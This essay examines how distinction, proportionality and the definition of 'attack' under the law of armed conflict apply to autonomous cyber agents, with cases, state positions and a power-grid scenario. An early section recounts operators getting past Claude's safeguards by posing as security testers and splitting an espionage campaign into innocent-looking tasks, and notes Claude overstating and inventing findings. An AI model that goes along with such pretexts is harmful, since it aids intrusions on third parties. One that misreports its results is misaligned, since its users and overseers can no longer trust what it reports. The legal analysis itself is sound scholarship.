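# Distinction and proportionality as rules of conduct for AI agents in cyber conflict

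## What autonomous cyber agents do, and when the law of armed conflict applies to them

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its central treaty on the choice of targets, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, dates from 1977, when negotiators had bombers and artillery in mind. Armed forces and intelligence services now also work through computer networks, and some have begun to give that work to software that can find a weakness, break in, defend a system or retaliate without a person approving each step. The law protects civilians mainly through the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Whether these principles can restrain such software depends first on what the software does and when the law applies.

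### What counts as an autonomous cyber agent

An autonomous cyber agent is software that pursues a goal through networks and chooses its own actions without real-time human approval. A person sets the goal, but the agent decides which machine to try next, which flaw to use, and when to stop. A scanning tool that an operator steers command by command is not an autonomous agent, however fast it runs.

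Some agents follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, in the form "if this happens, do A, otherwise do B". The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, write that it needed human help to get into the computers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, but then manipulated data there without real-time instructions. Its makers had programmed it to do damage only where it found a particular Siemens control program, and to stop spreading after a set date. Anyone with the source code could, in principle, have read every branch before launch.

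Learning systems get their behaviour from training on data instead of from branches written by a programmer, and they can adapt to a network their makers never saw. But nobody can list in advance everything they will do, or always explain afterwards why they did it. Agents built on large language models are learning systems, and nearly all the recent cases involve them. A military lawyer can check a fixed program's decisions on paper, but can only test a learning system and put limits on it.

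Agents of either kind can probe, defend or retaliate. Probing means exploring someone else's network for ways in. For example, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that inside one compromised organisation, the company's AI model, Claude, found the internal services by itself, mapped the whole network and identified the valuable databases.

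Defending means watching one's own network, fixing flaws and removing intruders. A US Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, including network analysts and analytic support, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), though this is still a plan.

An agent that retaliates acts outside the network it defends. Suppose an agent guarding a ministry traces a flood of malicious traffic to a server abroad, breaks in and wipes its disks. The real attacker had hijacked the server, which belongs to a clinic. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a related but cruder case from real intrusions, in which a script erased the remote-access programs of rival attackers.

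### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to unattended attacks

Ten years ago machines could do this only in a laboratory. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held an all-machine hacking tournament in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams had entered and seven reached the final. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page, the machines spent nearly twelve hours on a purpose-built network with no outside connection, finding flaws in previously unanalysed software, patching their own copies and looking for openings in their opponents'. They earned points for protecting their hosts, finding vulnerabilities and keeping the software working. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won, and DARPA (2016) announced that it would be the first machine to join the capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. It finished last in a field of 15 there,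 against the best human players, according to Communications of the ACM.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked innocent alone. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second, mostly with ordinary open-source tools.

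People still made the larger decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Strictly speaking, the system was therefore an autonomous cyber agent only between these approvals. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Such errors are tolerable in espionage but much more troubling when an agent has to tell a military server from a civilian one.

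By 2026 the approvals had begun to disappear. In April Anthropic declined to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish. It struggled against a hardened network with active defenders, which military networks should also have, but Anthropic has built stronger models since.

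On 16 November 2026, Google announced what its analysts believe to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without a human in the loop. According to Otto, the central tool, which Google calls "exploit_agent", compares widely used programs before and after a patch, infers the flaw from the change, writes an attack and launches it against systems that have not yet installed the patch. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or state. The tools were noisy and left many forensic traces, which may help investigators establish what happened.

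### Has anyone used one in a war?

There may now be a public report of an autonomous cyber agent in an armed conflict, although legal writers whose work was circulating in March 2026 still knew of none. In *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, Poda (2026) relays a report by Anthropic that Russian operators are handing their entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Russia is a party to an armed conflict, and agents that spy for its war effort take part in that conflict. Ilves and Rogers (2026), in *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks*, likewise describe Russian AI-powered hacks as proliferating, although "AI-powered" also covers operations with a person at every step. Handing over an espionage workflow is also a smaller step than letting an agent choose a target and damage it, which is when most of the rules on targeting apply.

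Other armed forces and hackers are also turning to AI for cyber operations. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) made public documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. In December 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reported evidence that Iranian hackers are using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure.

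### The three principles and the people they bind

The principle of distinction, set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, requires parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians, who lose that protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and Article 52 protects civilian objects. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, which is a risk with a worm that copies itself from machine to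 machine.

Proportionality concerns harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no number for "excessive". Whether a commander has broken the rule depends on what they reasonably expected before the attack, so unexpectedly severe harm is not by itself a violation, and an attack expected to cause excessive harm is a violation even if nobody dies.

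Under the principle of precaution, Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that keep incidental harm low. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive. Article 58 requires defenders to take precautions too, such as keeping military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. The duty to call off an attack is difficult to apply to an autonomous agent, because either a person has to monitor it or the agent has to be able to stop itself.

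Some states, including the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but customary law still binds them to the core of all three principles. Customary law arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Most of the detailed duties apply only to an "attack", and states disagree about which cyber operations are attacks.

None of these rules imposes duties on software, and a program cannot be put on trial. Treaties and custom bind states, and criminal law reaches the individuals who order or launch an unlawful attack. A "conduct rule for an agent" is therefore shorthand for a limit that people must build into the agent or enforce from outside. For example, an engineer might turn the rule against attacking hospitals into a list of networks that the agent has no means of entering, and a commander might order that the agent run for one hour against one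 named system. If the agent still shuts down a hospital, the legal inquiry turns to the engineer, the commander and their state.

Jeff Biller notes in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that some AI systems can find and exploit a flaw in milliseconds, far too fast for a legal adviser to approve each target. Biller expects armed forces to approve broad categories of capability beforehand, and to rely on design, training and testing. If that is right, writing the rules into a system will require states to decide what the rules mean, which they have so far avoided doing in public.

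### The threshold of armed conflict

Distinction and proportionality bind the parties only in an armed conflict. For wars between states, the threshold is in Article 2 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which covers declared war and "any other armed conflict" between parties to the Conventions. In the *Tadić* case in 1995, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave what is now the standard reading, that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. Within a state, it exists when there is protracted armed violence between the government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Neither kind of conflict has to be declared. Once a conflict exists, the law of armed conflict applies to the cyber operations that form part of it, as it does to physical attacks such as shelling.

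It is much less clear whether cyber operations alone can start an armed conflict. Stuxnet physically damaged centrifuges, and experts still disagree about whether that would have been enough. The case is weaker for an operation that corrupts data or makes a service unavailable without causing physical damage. States could settle the question, but Biller notes that they made no meaningful progress in 2025 on when cyber operations trigger an armed conflict.

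Most clashes between agents fall far below the threshold of armed conflict. GTG-1002 stole information, and states have never treated theft of information as a resort to armed force. The attackers of the French websites may have been ordinary criminals. In the July 2026 break-in at the software platform Hugging Face, the intruding agents belonged to a company, OpenAI, and no state was involved in any fighting.

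Other law governs such cases. A UN working group open to all member states agreed on the main points in its final report, published in the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025). Cyber conduct that falls short of the use of force may still violate another state's sovereignty or the ban on intervention in its affairs. The law of state responsibility determines when a state is legally responsible for the conduct, and the victim state may have a right to take countermeasures. Human rights law continues to apply. Domestic criminal law also applies to individual hackers, and it usually makes breaking into a computer an offence whatever the motive.

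The law restricts violence more in peacetime than in armed conflict. The law of armed conflict accepts that parties will destroy each other's military objectives, but in peacetime there are no military objectives in that sense. A state would therefore act unlawfully if it used an agent against a neighbour's radar network in peacetime, even if the agent had a built-in rule to damage only military systems and so respected distinction.

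The law that applies to an agent can change while the agent is running. Suppose state A places an agent in the railway signalling network of state B, with orders to observe. For six months, the main legal constraints are sovereignty, non-intervention and B's criminal law. Then A and B exchange missile fire, and from that day the agent's work against B comes under the law of armed conflict. If A now wants the agent to stop military trains, A's officers must verify the target, estimate the harm to passengers and be ready to call off the operation. The agent's code is still the same, so someone on A's side has to notice that the law has changed and replace the agent's limits accordingly.

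### Going to war and fighting one

Whether the law of armed conflict applies is a separate question from whether a state may use force in the first place, though the two are easy to confuse. The UN Charter governs the second question. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. A notice for *The Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2012) gives the traditional Latin names, *jus ad bellum* for the law on resorting to force and *jus in bello* for the law on conduct in armed conflict.

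Lawyers keep the law on when states may use force separate from the law on how they fight. If the victim of aggression could ignore distinction because its cause was just, every party would claim to be the victim. Both sides therefore owe civilians the same care. The separation also means that a state can strike a purely military server without harming any civilians and still breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because it had no right to use force.

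"Proportionality" means different things in the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. In self-defence, it compares the state's whole response with what the state needs to do to end or repel the armed attack. In the law of armed conflict, it compares the civilian harm an attacker expects from a single attack with that attack's military advantage. An engineer who programs an agent never to hit back harder than it was hit has implemented neither test.

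### The Tallinn Manual

No treaty spells out how these rules apply in computer networks. The most detailed attempt is the Tallinn Manual, in which independent experts restate how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, led the drafting under the direction of the American law professor Michael Schmitt. The first edition (2013) covered the gravest operations, those that amount to a use of force or happen during armed conflict. The second (2017), by nineteen experts, added the everyday incidents below those thresholds.

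The Tallinn Manual is not legally binding. States make international law through treaties and custom, and courts use scholars' writings only to help determine what the law is. NATO CCDCOE itself stresses that the Manual gives the views of the experts who wrote it, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. Legal advisers still rely on it because states have published so little of comparable detail. It offers limited help on agents. Liivoja and Väljataga observe that the second edition acknowledges, in its definitions of "software agents" and "worms", that such programs can operate autonomously, but does not examine the legal consequences.

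A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is in preparation. The University of Reading announced that the centre had committed to hosting the project, again with Schmitt as director. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) reported a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably to the third edition, though the notice does not name it. That edition does not seem to have come out by early December 2026.

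### What states agreed at the UN, and what they left open

States had a chance to settle matters themselves in the working group whose final report they adopted on 11 July 2025, after four years of talks. The group worked by consensus, so any delegation could block a sentence. In the report, states reaffirmed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to their use of information technology. They also reaffirmed sovereignty, non-intervention, the duty to settle disputes peacefully and the prohibition on the threat or use of force.

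States made much less progress on the law of armed conflict. The only substantive passage on it in the UN General Assembly document is a quotation from an expert group's 2021 report. The group noted that international humanitarian law applies only in situations of armed conflict, and recalled the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction "where applicable", but did not list precaution. It called for further study of how and when the principles apply, and added that recalling them "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". Otherwise, states recorded only that they had expressed views on the subject, without prejudice to their positions. Biller reads the report as reaffirming that the law of armed conflict applies, but that is a generous reading of the text.

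This thinness reflects disagreement among states. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) found in *International law* that most states affirmed that the law of armed conflict covers cyber operations during armed conflicts. Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia and China expressed reservations, arguing that saying so could legitimise military uses of the technology and militarise cyberspace. Several states replied that the law exists to limit harm to civilians and does not legitimise war. The reply seems right, since rules on bombing hospitals do not encourage air raids. But although thirteen states, including Brazil and Switzerland, submitted a working paper on the subject, none of the proposed wording on the law of armed conflict entered the second or third annual report. Global Partners Digital (2025) adds that a late edit also removed a reference to a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber activities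 during armed conflict.

Delegations also failed to agree on whether a cyber operation can amount to an armed attack that triggers self-defence, and on whether a state has a binding duty to stop harmful operations from its territory. Russia, Iran and others want a new treaty, and the report leaves that possibility open. Talks continue in a permanent UN body. In the 2025 report's chapter on threats, states noted that AI models have made malicious operations easier to carry out, but the chapter on international law does not mention AI.

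## When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The UN talks also left open what counts as an "attack", and most of the rules that protect civilians in war depend on the answer. The bans on targeting civilian objects and on indiscriminate attacks, the proportionality rule and most of the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I apply only to attacks. Suppose that, during a war, an agent makes a civilian bank's computers useless without physically damaging them. If that is an attack, it is unlawful, because the bank is a civilian object. If it is not, the attacker does not have to consider whether the harm to the bank's customers is excessive. An engineer building these rules into an agent therefore has to know which of its actions they cover before listing forbidden targets.

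Article 49(1) of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. An agent that responds violently to an intruder is therefore carrying out an attack, even though it is defending a network. Violence against civilians also counts, despite the words "against the adversary", since the ban on attacking civilians would otherwise make little sense. An "attack" is different from an "armed attack", which allows a state to use force in self-defence. The definition is difficult to apply to cyber operations because it depends on what counts as "violence".

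### From physical force to corrupted data

In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Rain Liivoja orders the possible readings of "attack" from narrowest to widest. Under the narrowest, no cyber operation is in itself an attack, because sending commands to a computer is not a violent act. This reading takes "acts of violence" literally, as a description of what the attacker does. Liivoja knows of nobody who publicly defends this view, though some of the states that refuse to discuss the subject may hold it.

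The first edition of the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) concludes that a cyber operation can be an attack even if it uses no physical force, because the violence lies in the consequences. Chemical and biological weapons do not usually strike their victims with physical force either, yet everyone accepts that using them is an attack. Similarly, opening a dam through its control system can drown the people downstream, just as bombing it can.

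The next reading requires physical harm. The experts unanimously adopted it as Rule 30, which became Rule 92 in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017). Under this rule, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Trivial damage is not enough. The experts relied on other articles of the Protocol, which describe harm in physical terms. The proportionality rule, for example, refers to loss of life, injury and damage to civilian objects.

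Israel also argued from history in a 2020 statement, which CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* reproduces along with those of other states. Israel noted that lawyers had never treated some kinds of electronic warfare, psychological warfare or economic sanctions as attacks. Physical harm can be indirect, however. Israel gives the example of an operation that crashes an aircraft by cutting the power at a military airfield, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of intensive-care patients who die when a hospital loses its electricity. Ireland objected in 2023 that if an attack requires physical harm, an operation could shut down a civilian electricity, banking or communications network and still fall outside the essential rules that protect civilians.

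The Tallinn experts disagreed over whether interfering with the way an object works can be "damage". Some thought it could not, but most accepted that it can if restoring the object requires replacing physical components, such as vital parts of an electricity grid's control system. The textual argument for the majority view is that a machine that needs a new part is damaged in the ordinary sense of the word, whether physical force or a computer command broke it. The majority then split over whether having to reinstall the operating system also counts as damage.

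The problem with the replacement test is that whether an operation counts as an attack depends on the repair. Two outages can cut power to the same homes for a week, but only the one that requires engineers to replace a circuit board will be an attack. The attacker may also be unable to know beforehand which repair the victim will need. Israel insists that damage is an objective, technical question that cannot depend on how the other side chooses to deal with a loss of function.

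A few of the experts went further and held that it does not matter how an attacker disables an object, because its owner loses the use of it either way. The ICRC took the same view in 2019, stating that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack "whether the object is disabled through kinetic or cyber means". This argument relies on the treaty's context and purpose. Article 52(2) lists "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture as something an attacker may do to a military objective, which suggests that an attack need not cause physical damage. A supporter of the physical test can reply that Article 52(2) describes lawful targets and does not define attacks.

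The more practical objection is that it is unclear where disabling begins. At a March 2023 workshop summarised in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023), participants disagreed over whether taking online banking offline would count. They were also unsure about a computer that still works, but more slowly because it is covertly running a second task. In 2019 France offered a workable test, which counts a temporary or reversible effect only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, for example by reinstalling a network. France does not count flooding a propaganda website with traffic, which it compares to jamming radio broadcasts.

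On the widest reading, an operation that corrupts or destroys data may be an attack even if every system keeps running. The text still requires damage to an "object", so supporters of this reading usually argue that data counts as an object.

### Is data an object?

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an "object" in the ordinary meaning of the word because it is intangible, and the ICRC's own 1987 commentary on the Protocol had described an object as something "visible and tangible". They accepted that deleting data can still be an attack if it hurts people, breaks things or, in some cases, stops computers from working. A minority objected that this would let an attacker erase extremely valuable civilian records without breaking any rule on targeting, and thought the severity of the harm mattered more than its nature. The majority answered that this was an argument about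 what the law ought to be.

Opinion has moved since then. Two legal scholars, Heather Harrison Dinniss and Kubo Mačák, argued in 2015 for treating data as an object. In *The Notion of 'Objects' during Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2015), Schmitt replied to critics of the majority in the same journal. By 2022, in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2022), he saw serious shortcomings in both positions. If data is not an object, the law protects a paper archive but not its electronic equivalent. If it is, armed forces could no longer carry out many of the psychological operations against enemy civilians that have long been part of war, because online these often involve altering civilian data.

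The war in Ukraine has also influenced views on whether data is an object. The Tallinn experts never considered a campaign like Russia's, which made aggressive use of wipers (malware that erases data). According to the Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2024), more and more scholars accept that data is an object in at least some circumstances. Most participants in the Estonian workshop agreed.

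France treats content data, such as records, as an object, but not the data that makes systems run. If an attacker deletes the latter, France judges the operation by its effect on the equipment. Schmitt finds this distinction appealing but doubts that the treaty provides a basis for it.

Treating data as an object also creates new lawful targets. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, imagine a wiper aimed at a power grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. If data is an object, the military applications are a possible target, and the attacker may have to delete them rather than destroy the building if that endangers civilians less. The loss of the social security records counts as incidental harm. If data is not an object, the attacker may target only the machines and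 buildings, and can leave the lost records out of the proportionality assessment.

### Where states stand

By the end of 2025, according to Biggio and Kastelic, 36 states had published positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, and 24 of those mentioned "attack". Of the 24, six leaned towards requiring physical harm, twelve leaned towards a wider test, and six did not elaborate or wanted further study. Only eleven states had addressed whether data is an object. Seven, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, hold that it is. Israel and Denmark hold that it is not, and two states are undecided.

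The table arranges some of the positions on "attack" roughly from narrow to wide, with the uncommitted states at the end.

| State | Year | What makes a cyber operation an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2020 | Death, injury or physical damage; loss of function alone is not enough |
| Denmark | 2023 | Death, injury or physical damage, including foreseeable secondary effects |
| Czech Republic | 2024 | Effects comparable to those of conventional weapons |
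| United Kingdom | 2021 | Effects the same as or similar to those of a kinetic attack |
| Ukraine (defence ministry) | 2026 | Physical harm, or loss of function that requires new physical components |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Physical damage, "including loss of functionality", equivalent to that from a kinetic attack |
| Italy | 2021 | More than minimal physical damage, human injury or death, or disruption of critical infrastructure |
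| Ireland | 2023 | Physical harm or loss of function in networks or electronic systems |
| France | 2019 | A system no longer provides its service, even temporarily, and the adversary must act to restore it |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Disabling a system, even reversibly; includes encryption by ransomware |
| Germany | 2021 | Harmful effects on systems or on the information in them |
| United States | 2016 | No fixed threshold; weighs the kind and scope of effects and the link to the conflict |
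| Brazil | 2021 | Calls for further reflection |
| Switzerland | 2021 | Physical harm at the very least; the rest "has yet to be clarified" |

A table makes these positions look firmer than they are. Biggio and Kastelic take New Zealand to mean permanent and irreversible loss of function, and so place it in the narrow group. CCDCOE lists it among the states for which disabling a system can count as an attack even without physical damage. An officer who has to write orders for an agent will not find such statements easy to interpret either.

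Ukraine's position is the most recent and comes from a state under attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, describes an internal Green Paper. It counts a cyber operation as an attack if the operation causes physical harm or requires physical components to be replaced. The majority of the Tallinn experts accepted the same test, although Zavorotko calls the Green Paper's approach a "middle position" between theirs and a broader reading.

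Zavorotko applies the test to the December 2023 operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The operation cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled bank terminals and relays for air-raid alerts. Zavorotko concludes that it was plausibly an attack. Under the Green Paper's own test, however, that conclusion requires physical damage, parts that had to be replaced, or deaths or injuries, for example because people missed an alert, and Zavorotko's account shows none of these. The conclusion is much easier to support under the French test, since Kyivstar plainly had to act to restore its service.

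### Why many states leave the question open

Most states have published nothing on what "attack" means, and some of the others seem content to stay vague. Schmitt explains this largely by self-interest. An unclear rule leaves a state's own operators more freedom, which appeals most to states with strong cyber forces, although the enemy gains the same freedom. Some governments want to wait until they know what the technology can do. Others fear that an enemy would ignore a strict rule and deny responsibility, since cyber operations are hard to see and trace. Ministries within a government may also disagree, with the defence ministry wanting freedom to act and the ministries responsible for civilians wanting them protected.

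A less cynical concern, raised by participants in the Estonian workshop, is that a broad definition could turn many existing cyber incidents into the start of an armed conflict. This would follow if an "attack" by one state on another also counted as a resort to armed force, the threshold for a war between states. A government might sincerely want hospitals' computers protected in wartime without wanting every disabled server in peacetime to trigger the law of armed conflict.

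Liivoja considers a new treaty unrealistic for now, so the law will have to develop through published positions, national legislation and military guidance. Schmitt expects states to abandon the requirement of physical harm as their societies come to depend more on computer networks. The published positions support that expectation by twelve states to six, but most states have not published one. Meanwhile, an armed force that limits what its agents may do has to choose a definition of "attack" for its own orders, even if its government never announces one.

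### One agent inside a power company

Suppose two states are at war, and one sends an agent into a power company that supplies only homes and shops in the other. The company is a civilian object. The agent scans its network and plants dormant access, a hidden way back in. Later it encrypts the billing records, disables the grid's control software and finally overloads a transformer until it burns out. The table shows whether each step is an attack under each reading.

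| Step | The act itself must be violent | Physical harm | Parts need replacing | System disabled | Data corrupted or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the network | No | No | No | No | No |
| Plants dormant access | No | No | No | No | No |
| Encrypts billing records | No | No | No | Yes, if billing stops | Yes |
| Disables control software | No | Only if injury or damage is foreseeable | As under physical harm, or if hardware must be replaced | Yes | Yes |
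| Burns out a transformer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the step counts as an attack, it is unlawful, because the company is not a military objective. Scanning is never an attack. Even Germany and Costa Rica, whose definitions of an attack are among the widest, exclude mere intrusion and the copying of data.

Dormant access is harder to classify than the table suggests. A back door that only lets the agent return is not an attack. But if the agent plants code that will burn out the transformer on a set date, this is an attack from the moment of planting under the 2013 commentary, whether or not the code ever runs. The experts compared it to laying a landmine, which the negotiators of Additional Protocol I considered an attack as soon as the mine directly endangers someone. Some of the experts thought that the attack begins only when the code activates. An operation that a firewall stops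 is still an attack if it would otherwise probably have caused the required harm.

The readings differ most clearly on encrypting the billing records. The lights stay on and nothing breaks, so anyone who defines an attack by physical harm or the need for new parts would not count this as one. Costa Rica would, because it counts ransomware as an attack even when the victim can recover the files. The ICRC also wants the law to protect essential civilian data, including companies' client files.

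CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* describes a fictional case close to that of the control software. An operation shuts down part of a grid and leaves many households without electricity for days, until technicians travel to each site and restart the equipment by hand. Nobody is hurt and no part needs replacing. Under the physical and replacement tests, this is not an attack, at least if the attacker could not have foreseen injuries. Under the French test it is, because the company had to act to restore its service. If the operation took place in midwinter or a hospital depended on the same line, deaths might be foreseeable, and the shutdown would then be an attack under the physical test as well.

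The choice of reading matters less when a cyber operation supports a physical strike. Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, expects this to be the usual pattern in war. He cites the 2007 Israeli air strike on a Syrian nuclear reactor, in which Israel reportedly used cyber techniques to neutralise the air defences temporarily. The Tallinn experts regarded such an operation as part of the attack, and so subject to all the rules on attacks. In October 2022 the hacking group Sandworm tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian grid operator while Russian missiles were hitting energy infrastructure. If that operation was part of the missile campaign, the rules on attacks applied to it whether or not the circuit breakers needed replacing.

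Rule 92 depends on what one can reasonably expect from an operation, but the person who launches an autonomous agent may not know which of the five steps it will take. There is no reason to expect damage if the agent is ordered to map the network and has no means of changing anything. But if it is ordered to put the company out of action by whatever means work, a burnt-out transformer is foreseeable from the start. It would then be hard to argue that the rules on attacks apply only once the agent reaches the transformer, since the last human decision came at launch.

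### What still protects civilians below the threshold

Even an operation that does not count as an attack is subject to the duty of constant care, which covers all military operations but is much less specific than the duties that govern attacks.

It is less clear whether distinction also applies. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their "operations", not just their attacks, only against military objectives. Three ICRC lawyers, Laurent Gisel, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Knut Dörmann, argued in 2020 that this forbids operations designed solely to disrupt civilians' internet services, even if nothing is disabled. The Tallinn experts held that distinction prohibits a cyber operation against civilians only when it amounts to an attack. Biggio and Kastelic first state that distinction also covers other military operations, but in their scenario of a wiper that causes no physical damage, only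 the duty of constant care and possibly some special protections apply under the narrow reading. The wording of Article 48 supports the ICRC lawyers' view, though Schmitt doubts that states will soon accept a rule that bars them from so many operations.

Some rules apply to cyber operations whether or not they count as attacks. The United States accepted in 2016 that an operation that seizes or destroys enemy property must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war, even if it is not an attack. The Tallinn experts agreed that the ban on collective punishment still applies. Schmitt proposes that states, without waiting for the law, adopt a policy of not interfering significantly with "essential civilian functions or services". The policy would also rule out operations below the threshold of attack if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the concrete benefit.

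Medical services have the firmest protection against cyber operations that fall short of an attack. The parties must respect and protect medical units, which means more than not attacking them, and the Tallinn experts extended this duty to medical computers, networks and data. Humanitarian relief operations and objects that civilians need to survive, such as drinking-water installations, also have special protection. If the agent in the power company moved on to a hospital and encrypted its patient records, the agent's operators could not defend themselves by arguing that data is not an object or that no machine was damaged.

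## Distinction: telling military from civilian systems and people

Once an operation counts as an attack, the people who launch it must direct it at military objectives or at people who are not protected from attack. Soldiers can usually tell a tank from a tractor by looking, but an army's server and a clinic's server may be the same model in the same rack. An agent has to infer which is which from clues such as network traffic, file names and user accounts.

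### The test for a military objective

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and attacking it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use. "Nature" refers to things that are military by design, such as fighter jets, and "location" to places that matter to an operation, such as a hill. "Use" is what the enemy does with the object now, and "purpose" is what the enemy intends to do with it later. The attacker must judge the advantage by the circumstances at the time. An advantage does not count if it is speculative or if it is purely economic, political or psychological, such as lower civilian morale.

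A command server, through which a headquarters sends orders to its units, is the simplest example. It is military by nature, even if civilian contractors run it. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, edited by Schmitt, reports that most of its experts thought disabling such an object always brings a definite advantage. A minority would still assess the attacker's gain case by case, and there might be none if the headquarters has already moved to another system.

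A civilian router that forwards the headquarters' messages contributes to military action by its use. The experts cautioned that one such router does not turn the whole network into a military objective. But they accepted that an attacker often cannot know which path the messages will take, and they compared computer networks to roads. If enemy troops are reasonably likely to use any road in a network, the attacker may treat the whole network as a military objective. This comparison seems too generous to attackers. An army has only a few roads to choose from, whereas internet traffic moves automatically to another path when one fails, so many civilian routers could be "reasonably likely" to carry military messages. The requirement of a definite advantage helps limit such attacks, because disabling one router achieves little if the messages take another route.

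If the enemy's hackers take over a student's laptop and pass their attacks through it to hide their location, the laptop contributes to military action by its use, even if the student knows nothing about it. The experts classed a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under one controller) as a means of warfare when someone attacks with it, but not the ordinary internet connections between attacker and target, because the attacker does not control those. A definite advantage from attacking the laptop is harder to show. If the hackers control 5,000 others, wiping this one changes nothing. Once they abandon it, it becomes a civilian object again, unless reliable information suggests that they will return to it.

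A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area whose computing power a provider rents to many customers. If an army runs its logistics or targeting software there, the machines running that software contribute to military action through their use. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, causing outages at banks and payment services. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities".

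The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the data centres had any military use, and the public evidence does not settle the question. According to Georgia Tech, US rules require cloud providers to keep military data in the United States or on US military bases unless they have special authorisation. But Iran was also in an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain, as the analysis in Just Security stresses, so use by their forces would also count as military use. An attacker needs evidence of what a particular site does, and cannot infer it from the provider's contracts with an army elsewhere.

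### Systems that soldiers and civilians share

Lawyers call a system with both military and civilian users "dual-use", but this is not a separate legal category. Under the Tallinn Manual, an object is either civilian or a military objective, and any use that contributes to military action makes it a military objective. The attacker must still take precautions to spare the civilian users and count the expected harm to them in the proportionality assessment.

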